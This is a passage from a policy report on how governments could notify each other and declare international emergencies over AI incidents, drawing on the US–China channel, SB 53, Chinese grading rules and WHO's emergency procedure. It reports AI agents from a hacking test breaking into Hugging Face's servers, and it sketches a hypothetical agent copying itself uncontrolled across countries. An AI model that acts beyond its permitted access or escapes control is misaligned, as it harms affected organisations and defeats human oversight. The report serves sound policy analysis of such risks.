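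Another obstacle is that American reports go to state agencies, which don't normally conduct foreign relations. Some state laws also restrict what agencies may pass on from companies' assessments of their internally used models. Arnold and Llerena argue that the restriction makes little sense, because those assessments may be the most useful for national security.

Suppose a California company had developed the agent that misrouted medicine in the port example. If lives were at immediate risk, the company would have 24 hours to tell a public authority. SB 53 would not require that authority to tell the Dutch government, even though the agent was running uncontrolled in Rotterdam.

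Companies could instead report directly to every country affected. Singer and colleagues expect that many governments will want such reports when AI models cause serious harm within their borders. Direct reporting is quick when there is one victim and the company knows who it is. It would work less well in the port example, where the company would have to contact dozens of governments under different laws while trying to stop its agent, and might not know which countries the copies had reached. Having one government receive a single report and pass it on to all the others would avoid these problems, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents.

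### The US–China channel

The most important agreement so far on notifying another government about AI is between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI. The idea of a dialogue came from their May summit in Beijing. Negotiators discussed AI and trade again shortly before the Washington visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

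China and the United States agreed to establish "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" and a dialogue to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The next round of talks was to take place in November. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement on the summit as light on details.

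The White House also announced a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

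The difference in names may be unimportant, since the White House presented "super intelligence" as a replacement for the usual term. But some people use "super intelligence" only for systems far more capable than humans. Under that definition, the American version might not cover an incident like the Medicare breach, while the Chinese version plainly would. Officials should agree on the definition before they need the channel.

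US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest account of how the US-China alert channel should work. Each government would be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The public statements don't specify which incidents are serious enough to report, who will staff the channel, or what either government should do after receiving an alert. Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither.

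As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the November talks, and it is unclear whether the talks took place that month. There is no public evidence that either government has tested the channel or sent an alert through it, so for now it is better described as a promise than a working system.

### How much to agree in advance

In July, before the two leaders agreed on the channel, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued for modest aims in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side demanding concessions in return. Each country would adopt safety measures because it found them useful. They would keep export controls on chips, Chinese access to American models and restrictions on open-source models off the agenda, because any of these topics could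 turn a technical discussion into a trade dispute.

MacCarthy and Schonander's main example is a US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that both delegations need senior officials and experts. They think the governments could discuss "red lines", limits that neither side should cross, only after building some trust.

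Others want more than an exchange of methods. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, thinks the dialogue could produce a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation and stolen models. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries need shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond, EconoTimes reports. Otherwise, one government might mistake a technical failure for an attack. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want officials to be in the habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

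LaRoche's fear is plausible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network instead of Hugging Face in July, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to an American company within a few days, while the company still didn't know it was responsible. A denial from Washington would have been sincere but wrong, and Beijing would have had little reason to believe it.

The two governments have more room for agreement here than the debate suggests. Red lines would require each to accept limits on its own conduct, and MacCarthy and Schonander have good reasons to think that they aren't ready for that. But they could agree on operating procedures without accepting such limits. They could name duty officers, test the line every month and agree on how quickly to acknowledge a message. MacCarthy and Schonander even suggest that each side might commit to contacting the other about urgent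 developments between meetings.

Shared criteria for reporting would be harder to negotiate, because a list of reportable incidents could reveal what each government worries about or can detect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that. Governments could get around this problem by setting a very low bar for using the channel and agreeing that a message is not an admission of fault.

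Governments should also be able to ask questions through the channel. Bessent described a government reporting incidents that involve its own models, which assumes that it knows whose models are responsible. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked, but OpenAI did not know that it had caused the attack. If a similar attack hit China, a Chinese official could ask whether any American company had lost track of its agents. The answer would be useful only if Washington could get the information from the companies, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to volunteer it.

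## Deciding which AI events count as an international emergency

A mistaken emergency declaration can do far more harm than a mistaken warning, so declaring needs a higher threshold than notifying. Legislators, standards bodies and scholars have defined serious AI events, mostly for other purposes, and their definitions conflict in some of the worst cases.

### Three definitions

Jon Truby's definition in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* is close to the working definition. It requires a risk of severe cross-border harm that no single country could cope with alone, and it also covers events in which AI is only a suspected cause. Truby expects most incidents never to reach this level.

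"Capacity" is the hardest part of this definition to apply. After an earthquake it mostly means money, rescuers and hospital beds, but in an AI emergency it would also mean legal and technical control over the AI system. Germany, for example, is rich but cannot switch off a model running in a Texas data centre. Truby doesn't say how much harm counts as severe, and wants governments to agree on common triggers and a basic severity scale.

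California's SB 53 does give figures. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
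- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These figures are political choices. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The thresholds also fit an international emergency badly, because a billion-dollar loss that the United States could easily absorb would exceed the annual output of some island states. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, although the legislature acknowledged that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future.

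China grades generative AI incidents on a four-level scale instead of using a single threshold. The levels in its draft guidance on generative AI services were particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*. The level depends on the effect on services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. Werner (2024), in *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, suggests that a manipulated model that disrupts public safety could be a "Grade 1" incident, the most serious grade.

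Under the final guidance, companies report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately and less severe ones routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. If Level 1 is the worst, as Werner's example implies, only incidents at the lowest level do not need immediate reporting. China's general cybersecurity rules have a similar cut-off and require reports only of incidents that are at least "relatively large" (Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025)). None of the criteria for AI incidents listed above concerns other countries, so a Level 1 incident could be entirely domestic.

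Words such as "critical" mean different things on different scales. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, which is for state agencies, puts exposing 100 people's personal information to an unauthorised AI system at its most serious level. That incident would be too minor to justify convening the world's governments. An international body would have to regrade the incidents countries reported to it, or persuade them to use a common scale, as they do for nuclear events.

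Agreeing on numerical thresholds may be easier than it looks. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They find this definition consistent with California's SB 53 and with the most severe level in China's disaster relief plan, so American and Chinese officials could use it as a starting point.

### Why AI events are hard to classify

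The cause of an emergency may be unclear for days. Truby expects the first signs of an AI emergency to look like an ordinary outage or security failure. When Hugging Face announced the July attack, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model powered them (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Truby is right to include suspected cases, but officials would need criteria for deciding when a suspicion is credible, or any large power cut could count as an AI emergency.

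It would help to judge severity and cause separately. If card payments fail in ten countries, governments need to respond whatever the cause. The cause matters more when they choose how to respond, because shutting down a model is useless if a damaged cable caused the failure.

Warning signs sometimes appear before any harm occurs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. Two weeks later, agents in such tests broke into Hugging Face. The decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because staff expected agents in a hacking test to attempt intrusions.

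A model can also be dangerous without any incident. Serious-incident reporting under the EU's AI Act requires an "incident" or "malfunction", as DLA Piper (2025) explains. Under the European Commission's guidance, an incident is generally an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, particularly one with actual or potential negative consequences. This definition covers some near misses, but it fits less well if a model works as intended and researchers then discover that it can also help people make weapons. The United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*.

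Developers have experimented with their own thresholds. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, in which crossing a "yellow line" calls for extra precautions and crossing a "red line" can trigger limits on a model's development or release. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed one of its thresholds. But a new capability alone shouldn't normally count as an international emergency, because models gain capabilities so often that the emergency would never end. The case for declaring one is much stronger when dangerous people can use the capability and defenders are not ready for it.

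Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it after its release. A declaration about one would therefore have to concentrate on defence, such as repairing the software that the model is good at attacking. Banning the model could backfire, because defenders may need open-weight models too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Because a dangerous model's files will outlast any emergency, the declaration should end when defences have caught up.

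Emergency law is least suited to slow harms. Wilkinson and colleagues include dependence on a few AI providers among the systemic risks of AI. This dependence may grow for years without becoming an emergency on any particular day, and California's "single incident" rule would exclude it. Excluding it from emergency declarations is sensible because emergency powers exist for dangers that develop faster than legislatures can act. A danger that takes five years to develop leaves time to pass a law. Governments should still monitor slow trends, because growing dependence would make a sudden failure much worse.

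### When to risk a false alarm

Officials will rarely be certain that an emergency is real, so they need to decide how likely it must be before they act. Let p be the probability that it is real, B the net harm that declaring now would avert if it is, and C the cost of a false alarm. The expected benefit of declaring is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Declaring is therefore better than not declaring when

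pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(B + C).

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a timely declaration prevents 19. The threshold for declaring an emergency is then a 1/(19 + 1), or 5%, probability that the danger is real. A milder alert, such as a request that companies check their systems, might do 0.1 units of harm if it proved false and prevent 5 if the danger were real. Its threshold would be 0.1/(5 + 0.1), or about 2%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either kind of harm for an AI emergency.

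The option of a milder alert also raises the probability at which the full declaration makes sense. At 5%, the full declaration has an expected value of zero, while the alert has a positive one. If officials can choose only one, the declaration becomes the better choice at about 6%.

| Probability that the emergency is real | Expected value of a full declaration | Expected value of a milder alert | Better choice |
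| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.80 | −0.05 | Neither |
| 3% | −0.40 | +0.05 | Milder alert |
| 5% | 0 | +0.16 | Milder alert |
| 10% | +1.00 | +0.41 | Full declaration |

Under a new rule, OpenAI pauses an activity after a severe alert unless staff can quickly rule the alert out, which fits this reasoning. Pausing an experiment causes little disruption, so a fairly small chance of danger is enough to justify it. Shutting down a service that hospitals use would require much stronger evidence.

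Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because an incident can grow in the meantime. One that doubles in size every six hours becomes 256 times as large in two days. In the port example, ten machines running stray copies of the agent on Monday morning would become 2,560 by Wednesday morning. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. That attack didn't spread this way, but one that doubled every six hours would have grown about 65,000-fold in that time. Real growth would slow as the agent ran out of machines it could reach.

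Waiting can still be right if the evidence will arrive soon. Suppose the probability of a real emergency is 10% and a test will settle the matter by tonight. With the same illustrative numbers, declaring now has an expected value of 1. Waiting removes the risk of a false alarm, but the declaration will avert less harm if the emergency is real. Waiting is better only if a declaration tonight could still avert more than 10 of the original 19 units. It probably could for a slow software fault, but it might not for a fast-spreading agent.

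### What the formula leaves out

A low threshold produces many false alarms. If officials declared an emergency whenever the probability was exactly 5%, they would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Each mistake might make governments less willing to respond the next time, which would reduce B. If lost credibility cut B from 19 to 4, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. The harm attributed to a false alarm should therefore include its effect on future declarations, although that effect is hard to estimate.

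People will also disagree about the probability p. There are too few past AI emergencies to calculate a reliable rate, and a developer might put p at 1% when a government institute puts it at 15%. With a threshold of 5%, the outcome would depend on whose estimate was used. Officials could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on observable signs, such as an agent copying itself onto machines in three countries. The International Health Regulations similarly give governments four questions to answer about an outbreak. Officials would still have to use judgement, but they would be judging more specific questions.

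Extreme estimates of B are also a problem. If someone persuades officials that a declaration could avert 999 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and even a rather speculative danger would meet it. An official who wanted emergency powers could exploit this. But ignoring extreme harms would also be wrong, because some AI risks may be that large. The best response to an extreme but unlikely danger seems to be a small, reversible first step, with stronger measures only if evidence accumulates.

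The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A shutdown that protects forty countries might bankrupt one company or close one country's main port. Those who bear the losses from false alarms will want a higher threshold for declaring an emergency than those a declaration protects, and may refuse to cooperate unless someone compensates them.

### Three test cases

The definitions give different answers for the Hugging Face attack, a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers, and evidence that a released model greatly helps people make biological weapons. No authority has ruled on these cases, so the answers in the table are judgements.

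| Event | Truby's definition | China's four levels | California's "catastrophic risk" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face attack | No, because the harm was limited | Probably a middle level | No, because the damage was far below $1 billion |
| Failure of the major AI providers | Yes, if it lasts long enough | Probably the highest level | No, because an outage is not on the list of dangerous conduct |
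| Evidence of help with biological weapons | Probably | Unclear, because no harm has occurred | Yes, unless similar information is already public |

The attack on Hugging Face was serious for the company. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. But Hugging Face removed the agents itself and found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that developers around the world download. If they had, the attack could have spread to many other organisations.

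A declaration would therefore have been excessive, but a mild alert would have made sense on 16 July, when nobody outside OpenAI could know whose agents they were or what else they were attacking. Asking companies to check for stray agents would have taken little effort and might have led OpenAI to find its own before 19 July.

A simultaneous failure of the major AI providers is the clearest emergency of the three. Yet California's definition excludes it, however many people die, because it covers only harm from models that make weapons, commit crimes or evade control, not harm from models that stop working. The length of the outage matters most. Hospitals may cope for an hour with paper records, but a three-day failure could be more than any country can handle. Officials should probably issue an alert at once and declare an emergency if the providers cannot give a credible estimate of when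 service will return.

Evidence that a released model helps people make biological weapons would call for a different kind of response. Researchers can test for this by comparing how well people perform with the model and with other tools, such as search engines. Such a study could reveal a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident might not cover the finding.

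If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict it, and an international declaration may add little. If its files are public, governments might need to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders and prepare medical countermeasures in many countries at once. But potential attackers would learn from a public declaration which model to download, so B could be small or even negative even though the danger is real. A confidential alert to governments would be safer until the most urgent defences are ready.

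### The case for graded alerts

These three events need different responses, and a body that could only declare an emergency or stay silent would handle at least two of them badly. A graded alert would let it act on weak evidence without imposing the costs of a full declaration. The scale could have three levels:

1. A confidential notice asks governments and companies to check their systems and preserve their records.
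2. A public or confidential alert puts response teams on standby and starts a fixed schedule of reviews.
3. A full declaration activates the money, staff and legal powers that governments have attached to it.

Under such a scheme, the Hugging Face attack would have reached the first level. The biological evidence would start at the second level, in confidence, and a long failure of the main providers would reach the third. Governments need to agree beforehand on the consequences of each level. Otherwise the scale would only describe events, as the nuclear severity scale does, and would not start a response.

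The best objection to graded alerts is that they make delay easier. Officials who fear the political consequences of a declaration could choose the middle level and stay there while the danger grew. A related worry arose in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy director of METR, which evaluates AI models, feared that giving up "binary thresholds" could allow a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step provokes a response.

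Fixed deadlines would limit this danger. A second-level alert could expire after 48 hours unless officials renewed, raised or lowered it and, where secrecy allowed, published their reasons. But 48 hours is far too long for an incident that doubles every six hours, so the first review should come within a few hours. Certain observable events, such as uncontrolled copies of an agent in several countries, could also raise the alert automatically, and officials would then have to justify lowering it.

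## How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

WHO has a written procedure for every step from the first report of an outbreak to the end of the emergency. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement with 197 parties at the end of 2025, require governments to report dangerous events. They also let one official, WHO's Director-General, decide whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), even if the affected country disagrees. After that decision, WHO can only give governments non-binding advice.

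### Reporting an outbreak

Suppose hospitals in a coastal city admit thirty people with a pneumonia that doctors cannot identify. Article 6 requires the government to assess the event and, if it may be a PHEIC, to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Officials use a test in Annex 2 of the Regulations. PAHO's *Risk assessment*, guidance from the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's office for the Americas, sets out its four questions, which in slightly simplified form are:

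- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. This threshold is low, since eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers meet it. If several of the patients were in intensive care, the pneumonia would probably meet it at once, because it would be both serious and unusual, as an unidentified illness. The government would then have to notify WHO before anyone knew whether the illness spread between people.

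If only one answer is yes, the government does not have to notify WHO yet, but the chart in WHO's *Annex 2 Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* tells officials to reassess when they learn more. Governments must always report smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new subtypes of human influenza.

The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first patient, so a slow assessment delays the report without breaking the deadline. Annex 1 limits this delay by requiring national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Together, the two limits give a government about three days to tell WHO after it hears of the pneumonia. They don't help if a hospital or a mayor hides the cases.

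### When a government does not report

WHO doesn't have to wait for the government, because Article 9 lets it use reports from other sources, such as doctors, journalists and foreign laboratories. Other countries that find an infected traveller or contaminated goods from abroad must also tell WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable.

Before acting on an unofficial report, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. Under Article 10, the government has 24 hours to reply and to hand over the public health information it has. WHO also offers to help assess the risk. If the government declines the offer and the danger is great enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks the changes to the text, shows that it read "may" before 2024.

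WHO can use evidence from sources other than the government concerned, demand an answer from that government, and then decide whether there is an emergency. This gives it a stronger position than the IAEA had in 2017, when no state admitted releasing a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. But WHO's experts still cannot enter a country without its government's agreement.

Article 11 generally stops WHO from sharing a government's report with other countries until an event such as an emergency declaration or confirmed spread across borders. This confidentiality probably makes governments more willing to report early, but neighbouring countries may learn of an outbreak later than WHO does.

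### Who decides

Article 1 defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and could require a coordinated international response. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not define "extraordinary". The Director-General does not need to show that any country is overwhelmed. The working definition of an AI emergency is stricter in this respect, because it requires harm beyond one state's capacity.

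The Regulations define "disease" as any illness or medical condition, whatever its origin, that could cause significant harm. O'Donnell, Switzer and colleagues note in *What Can International Disaster Law Learn from Global Health Responses?* (2025) that even nuclear contamination could fall under the Regulations. An outbreak that someone started with an AI model's help could therefore be a PHEIC, although WHO would have no authority over the model. If a failure of AI providers closed hospitals, it would not qualify unless it led to disease spreading between countries.

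Article 12 requires a Director-General who thinks a PHEIC is under way to consult the affected government. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what to recommend. If they haven't agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. The government may present its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting.

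The Director-General then decides whether to declare a PHEIC. Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the government's information, the Annex 2 test, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risk that the event will harm health, spread internationally or disrupt international traffic. The Director-General does not have to follow the committee's advice, and declared a PHEIC over mpox in 2022 although the committee had not reached a consensus.

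The committee also depends on the Director-General, who appoints the experts on WHO's roster (including one at the request of each state), chooses the committee's members for each event and sets its agenda. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. Members elect their own chair, but a Director-General who wanted a particular answer could, to some extent, pick people likely to give it.

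### What a declaration changes

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. These can range from checking travellers' recent movements to quarantining people or refusing them entry, and they may cover goods. Under Article 17, the Director-General must consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect health equally well. The Regulations define the recommendations as "non-binding advice", so WHO cannot make a government close or reopen an airport.

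Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. They cannot continue beyond the second annual meeting of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, after the declaration. Since the Assembly usually meets in May, recommendations from an April declaration could last about 13 months and those from a June declaration about 23. The declaration itself has no expiry date and stands until the Director-General finds that the event no longer meets the definition. Affected countries can propose ending it.

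Article 43 also allows governments to take stricter measures than WHO recommends if those measures protect health at least as well and no reasonably available alternative would restrict travel and trade less. Governments must base these measures on scientific principles and the available evidence. A government that turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally inform WHO within 48 hours and explain why. WHO may ask it to reconsider, and the government must review the measure within three months.

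These rules are hard to enforce. A country that loses its flights can ask for talks, but arbitration requires the consent of both sides, and the Regulations set no penalties. A government that closes its borders without good evidence may therefore face few consequences for breaking the Regulations. The prospect of such closures also discourages reporting, because the country that warns WHO promptly may be the first to lose visitors and exports.

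### Why states gave one official this power

The 1969 Regulations covered only six diseases, and by 1981 just three: cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). In 1995 the Assembly asked for a major revision because travel and trade were increasing and new diseases were spreading. The revision was unfinished when SARS, a previously unknown and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002.

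China had no duty under the Regulations to report SARS, and it gave WHO its first official account only in February 2003, after WHO had asked about rumours. In March, WHO issued a global alert on its own initiative. In April it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and later to Toronto and Beijing. The Regulations gave WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, no clear authority to issue the alert or the travel advice. Canada protested, and WHO withdrew its advice on Toronto about a week after issuing it.

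The outbreak ended that July, after about 8,000 people had fallen ill and nearly 800 had died. It showed that a quick warning from WHO was useful, particularly when the affected government was slow to speak. But the Toronto advice had also shown that WHO could damage a city's economy without following any agreed procedure. *Post-pandemic reform discussions in international health law* (2024) traces the 2005 revision of the Regulations to the weaknesses that SARS revealed.

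The revision both authorised and limited the Director-General's power. Brundtland had acted without a legal definition, a compulsory consultation or an expiry date, and the new text required all three. Giving this power to one official was probably the practical choice, because the Assembly normally meets once a year and the Director-General had just shown that one person could act quickly. States also kept the right to ignore the advice, which limited how much they gave up.

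### The 2024 amendments

After COVID-19, states proposed more than 300 changes to the Regulations. They adopted a much smaller set in June 2024, which took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The main change to the alert system was to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General declares through the same procedure as a PHEIC. Every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC.

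| | PHEIC | Pandemic emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Disease of any origin | Communicable disease only |
| Spread | A risk to other countries | Wide spread in several countries, or a high risk of it |
| Health systems | No condition | Beyond their capacity to respond, or at high risk of it |
| Society and the economy | No condition | Substantial disruption, or a high risk of it |
| Response | May need international coordination | Needs rapid, enhanced international action across government and society |

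So far, a pandemic emergency, the higher level, has few legal effects beyond those of a PHEIC. Under the Regulations, either level leads to temporary recommendations and obliges WHO to help countries obtain vaccines, tests and medicines. Declaring a pandemic emergency mainly shows governments that the Director-General considers the danger exceptional even for a PHEIC.

States rejected a proposed "early action alert", a lower level for events that fell short of a PHEIC but still needed WHO advice. They also created a committee to help countries carry out the Regulations, but gave it no power to punish those that don't. The United States and the EU had wanted a stronger way to check compliance.

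### The states that said no

South Centre (2025), a policy institute of developing countries, explains that amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) said they needed more time for parliamentary or other domestic approval. Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines promised to withdraw their rejections once they had that approval, and Brazil said it would try to get its own reversed. In 2022, states had cut the time for rejecting amendments from 18 months to 10, which probably added to the number of rejections.

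The other four were Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States. Argentina cited legal, institutional and budgetary implications, Israel referred only to "current circumstances", and Italy gave no reason in its letter. US Health Secretary Robert Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the amendments could undermine the country's "sovereign right to determine our own health policy", according to 9colonne's *WHO USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports that the United States sent its formal rejection in July 2025. An earlier US administration had started the amendment process in January 2022 by proposing a broad set of changes.

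South Centre calls the rejections misguided. The sovereignty argument is a weak objection to the declaration power, because WHO's recommendations remain voluntary. It is stronger against the binding duties, such as the duty to build a country's capacity to address misinformation during outbreaks. Switzerland accepted the amendments but made a reservation to that duty, citing freedom of expression.

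Countries that rejected the amendments remain under an older version of the Regulations and have not accepted the pandemic emergency level. If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, the practical damage would be small, because the older rules on PHEICs would still apply to those countries.

### The Pandemic Agreement and US membership

WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. It has no emergency procedure of its own and relies on the Director-General's decisions under the Regulations. Under the agreement, if the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation.

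None of this is in force. The treaty needs 60 ratifications, and O'Donnell and colleagues explain that countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. In November 2026, governments recommitted to finishing the annex for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress after two weeks of talks.

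The amendments entered into force about 15 months after adoption, while the Pandemic Agreement is still not open for signature 18 months after its adoption. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty requires more of governments, but it suggests that an AI alert system would start sooner if countries joined an existing framework whose changes applied to them unless they opted out.

The United States gave a year's notice in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO, and has treated itself as a non-member since January 2026. Countries outside WHO can take part in the Regulations, as the Holy See does, so leaving doesn't necessarily cut a country off from WHO's alerts. Even so, WHO now has to manage emergencies without the United States as a member, and US consent would matter more than any other country's for AI.

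### Choices for an AI system

Having one official decide with advice from a committee, as WHO does, would suit AI emergencies better than a vote among governments, which could take days to arrange. The process would have to be much faster than WHO's, though, because a fast-spreading AI agent could do great harm in the 48 hours that WHO allows for agreement with the affected country. The official might consult for two or three hours and then issue an alert that would lapse after a day unless the committee had reviewed it.

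Drafters would also have to settle which government to consult. An outbreak happens where the patients are, but in the port example the developer might be in California, the stray copies in Rotterdam and the missing medicine in forty ports. The developer's government should be heard because it can get information from the company, but giving it a veto would recreate the problem that states tried to solve after SARS.

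Publishing the experts' advice would make it easier to see whether the decision-maker had ignored it. WHO's Emergency Committee writes a brief summary after each meeting, and the Director-General sends the committee's views to all parties and later makes them public. The Regulations don't require a public record of the debate or give members a right to publish a dissent. WHO's Review Committee, which advises on the Regulations themselves, decides by majority vote, and members who disagree can add their own report. An AI committee could adopt those stronger rules and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

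The number of alert levels may be the hardest choice to negotiate. A mild alert would be especially useful for AI, but health negotiators refused to create one. Governments may fear that even a mild public alert will lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. A confidential notice would carry less of that risk, so governments might accept it more readily.

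## The speed and politics of World Health Organization declarations

WHO's Director-General has declared nine international health emergencies since the revised Regulations took effect in 2007. The fastest declaration came seven days after a government reported the disease, and the slowest took almost a year. Governments have 24 hours to report a dangerous event, but the Regulations set no deadline for the Director-General to convene the Emergency Committee or reach a decision.

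| Emergency | First notice to WHO | First committee meeting | Declaration | End | Days from notice to declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 7 |
| Polio | No single notice | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | Continuing | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 138 |
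| Zika | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 94 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 30 |
| Mpox | 13 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 71 |
| Mpox, new variant | No single notice | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | – |
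| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | Continuing | 12 |

The starting dates involve some judgement. For Zika, the table uses Brazil's report of an unusual number of babies born with small heads, although Brazilian laboratories had found the virus months earlier. Polio and the 2024 variant of mpox had been spreading for some time, so no single report marks the start. For the other seven emergencies, the median delay was 71 days.

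Arranging a meeting takes little of this time. In 2009 the committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. In West Africa, 136 of the 138 days passed before the committee first met. In the Congo it met after 77 days, but another 273 passed before the declaration. An AI emergency system would therefore need rules for who can convene the experts and who decides. Letting any affected government call a meeting would stop one hesitant official from blocking the process.

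### H1N1: a fast declaration and a backlash

In April 2009, doctors in Mexico and the United States found a new strain of influenza, H1N1. Director-General Margaret Chan convened the committee on 25 April and declared the first PHEIC the same day, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*.

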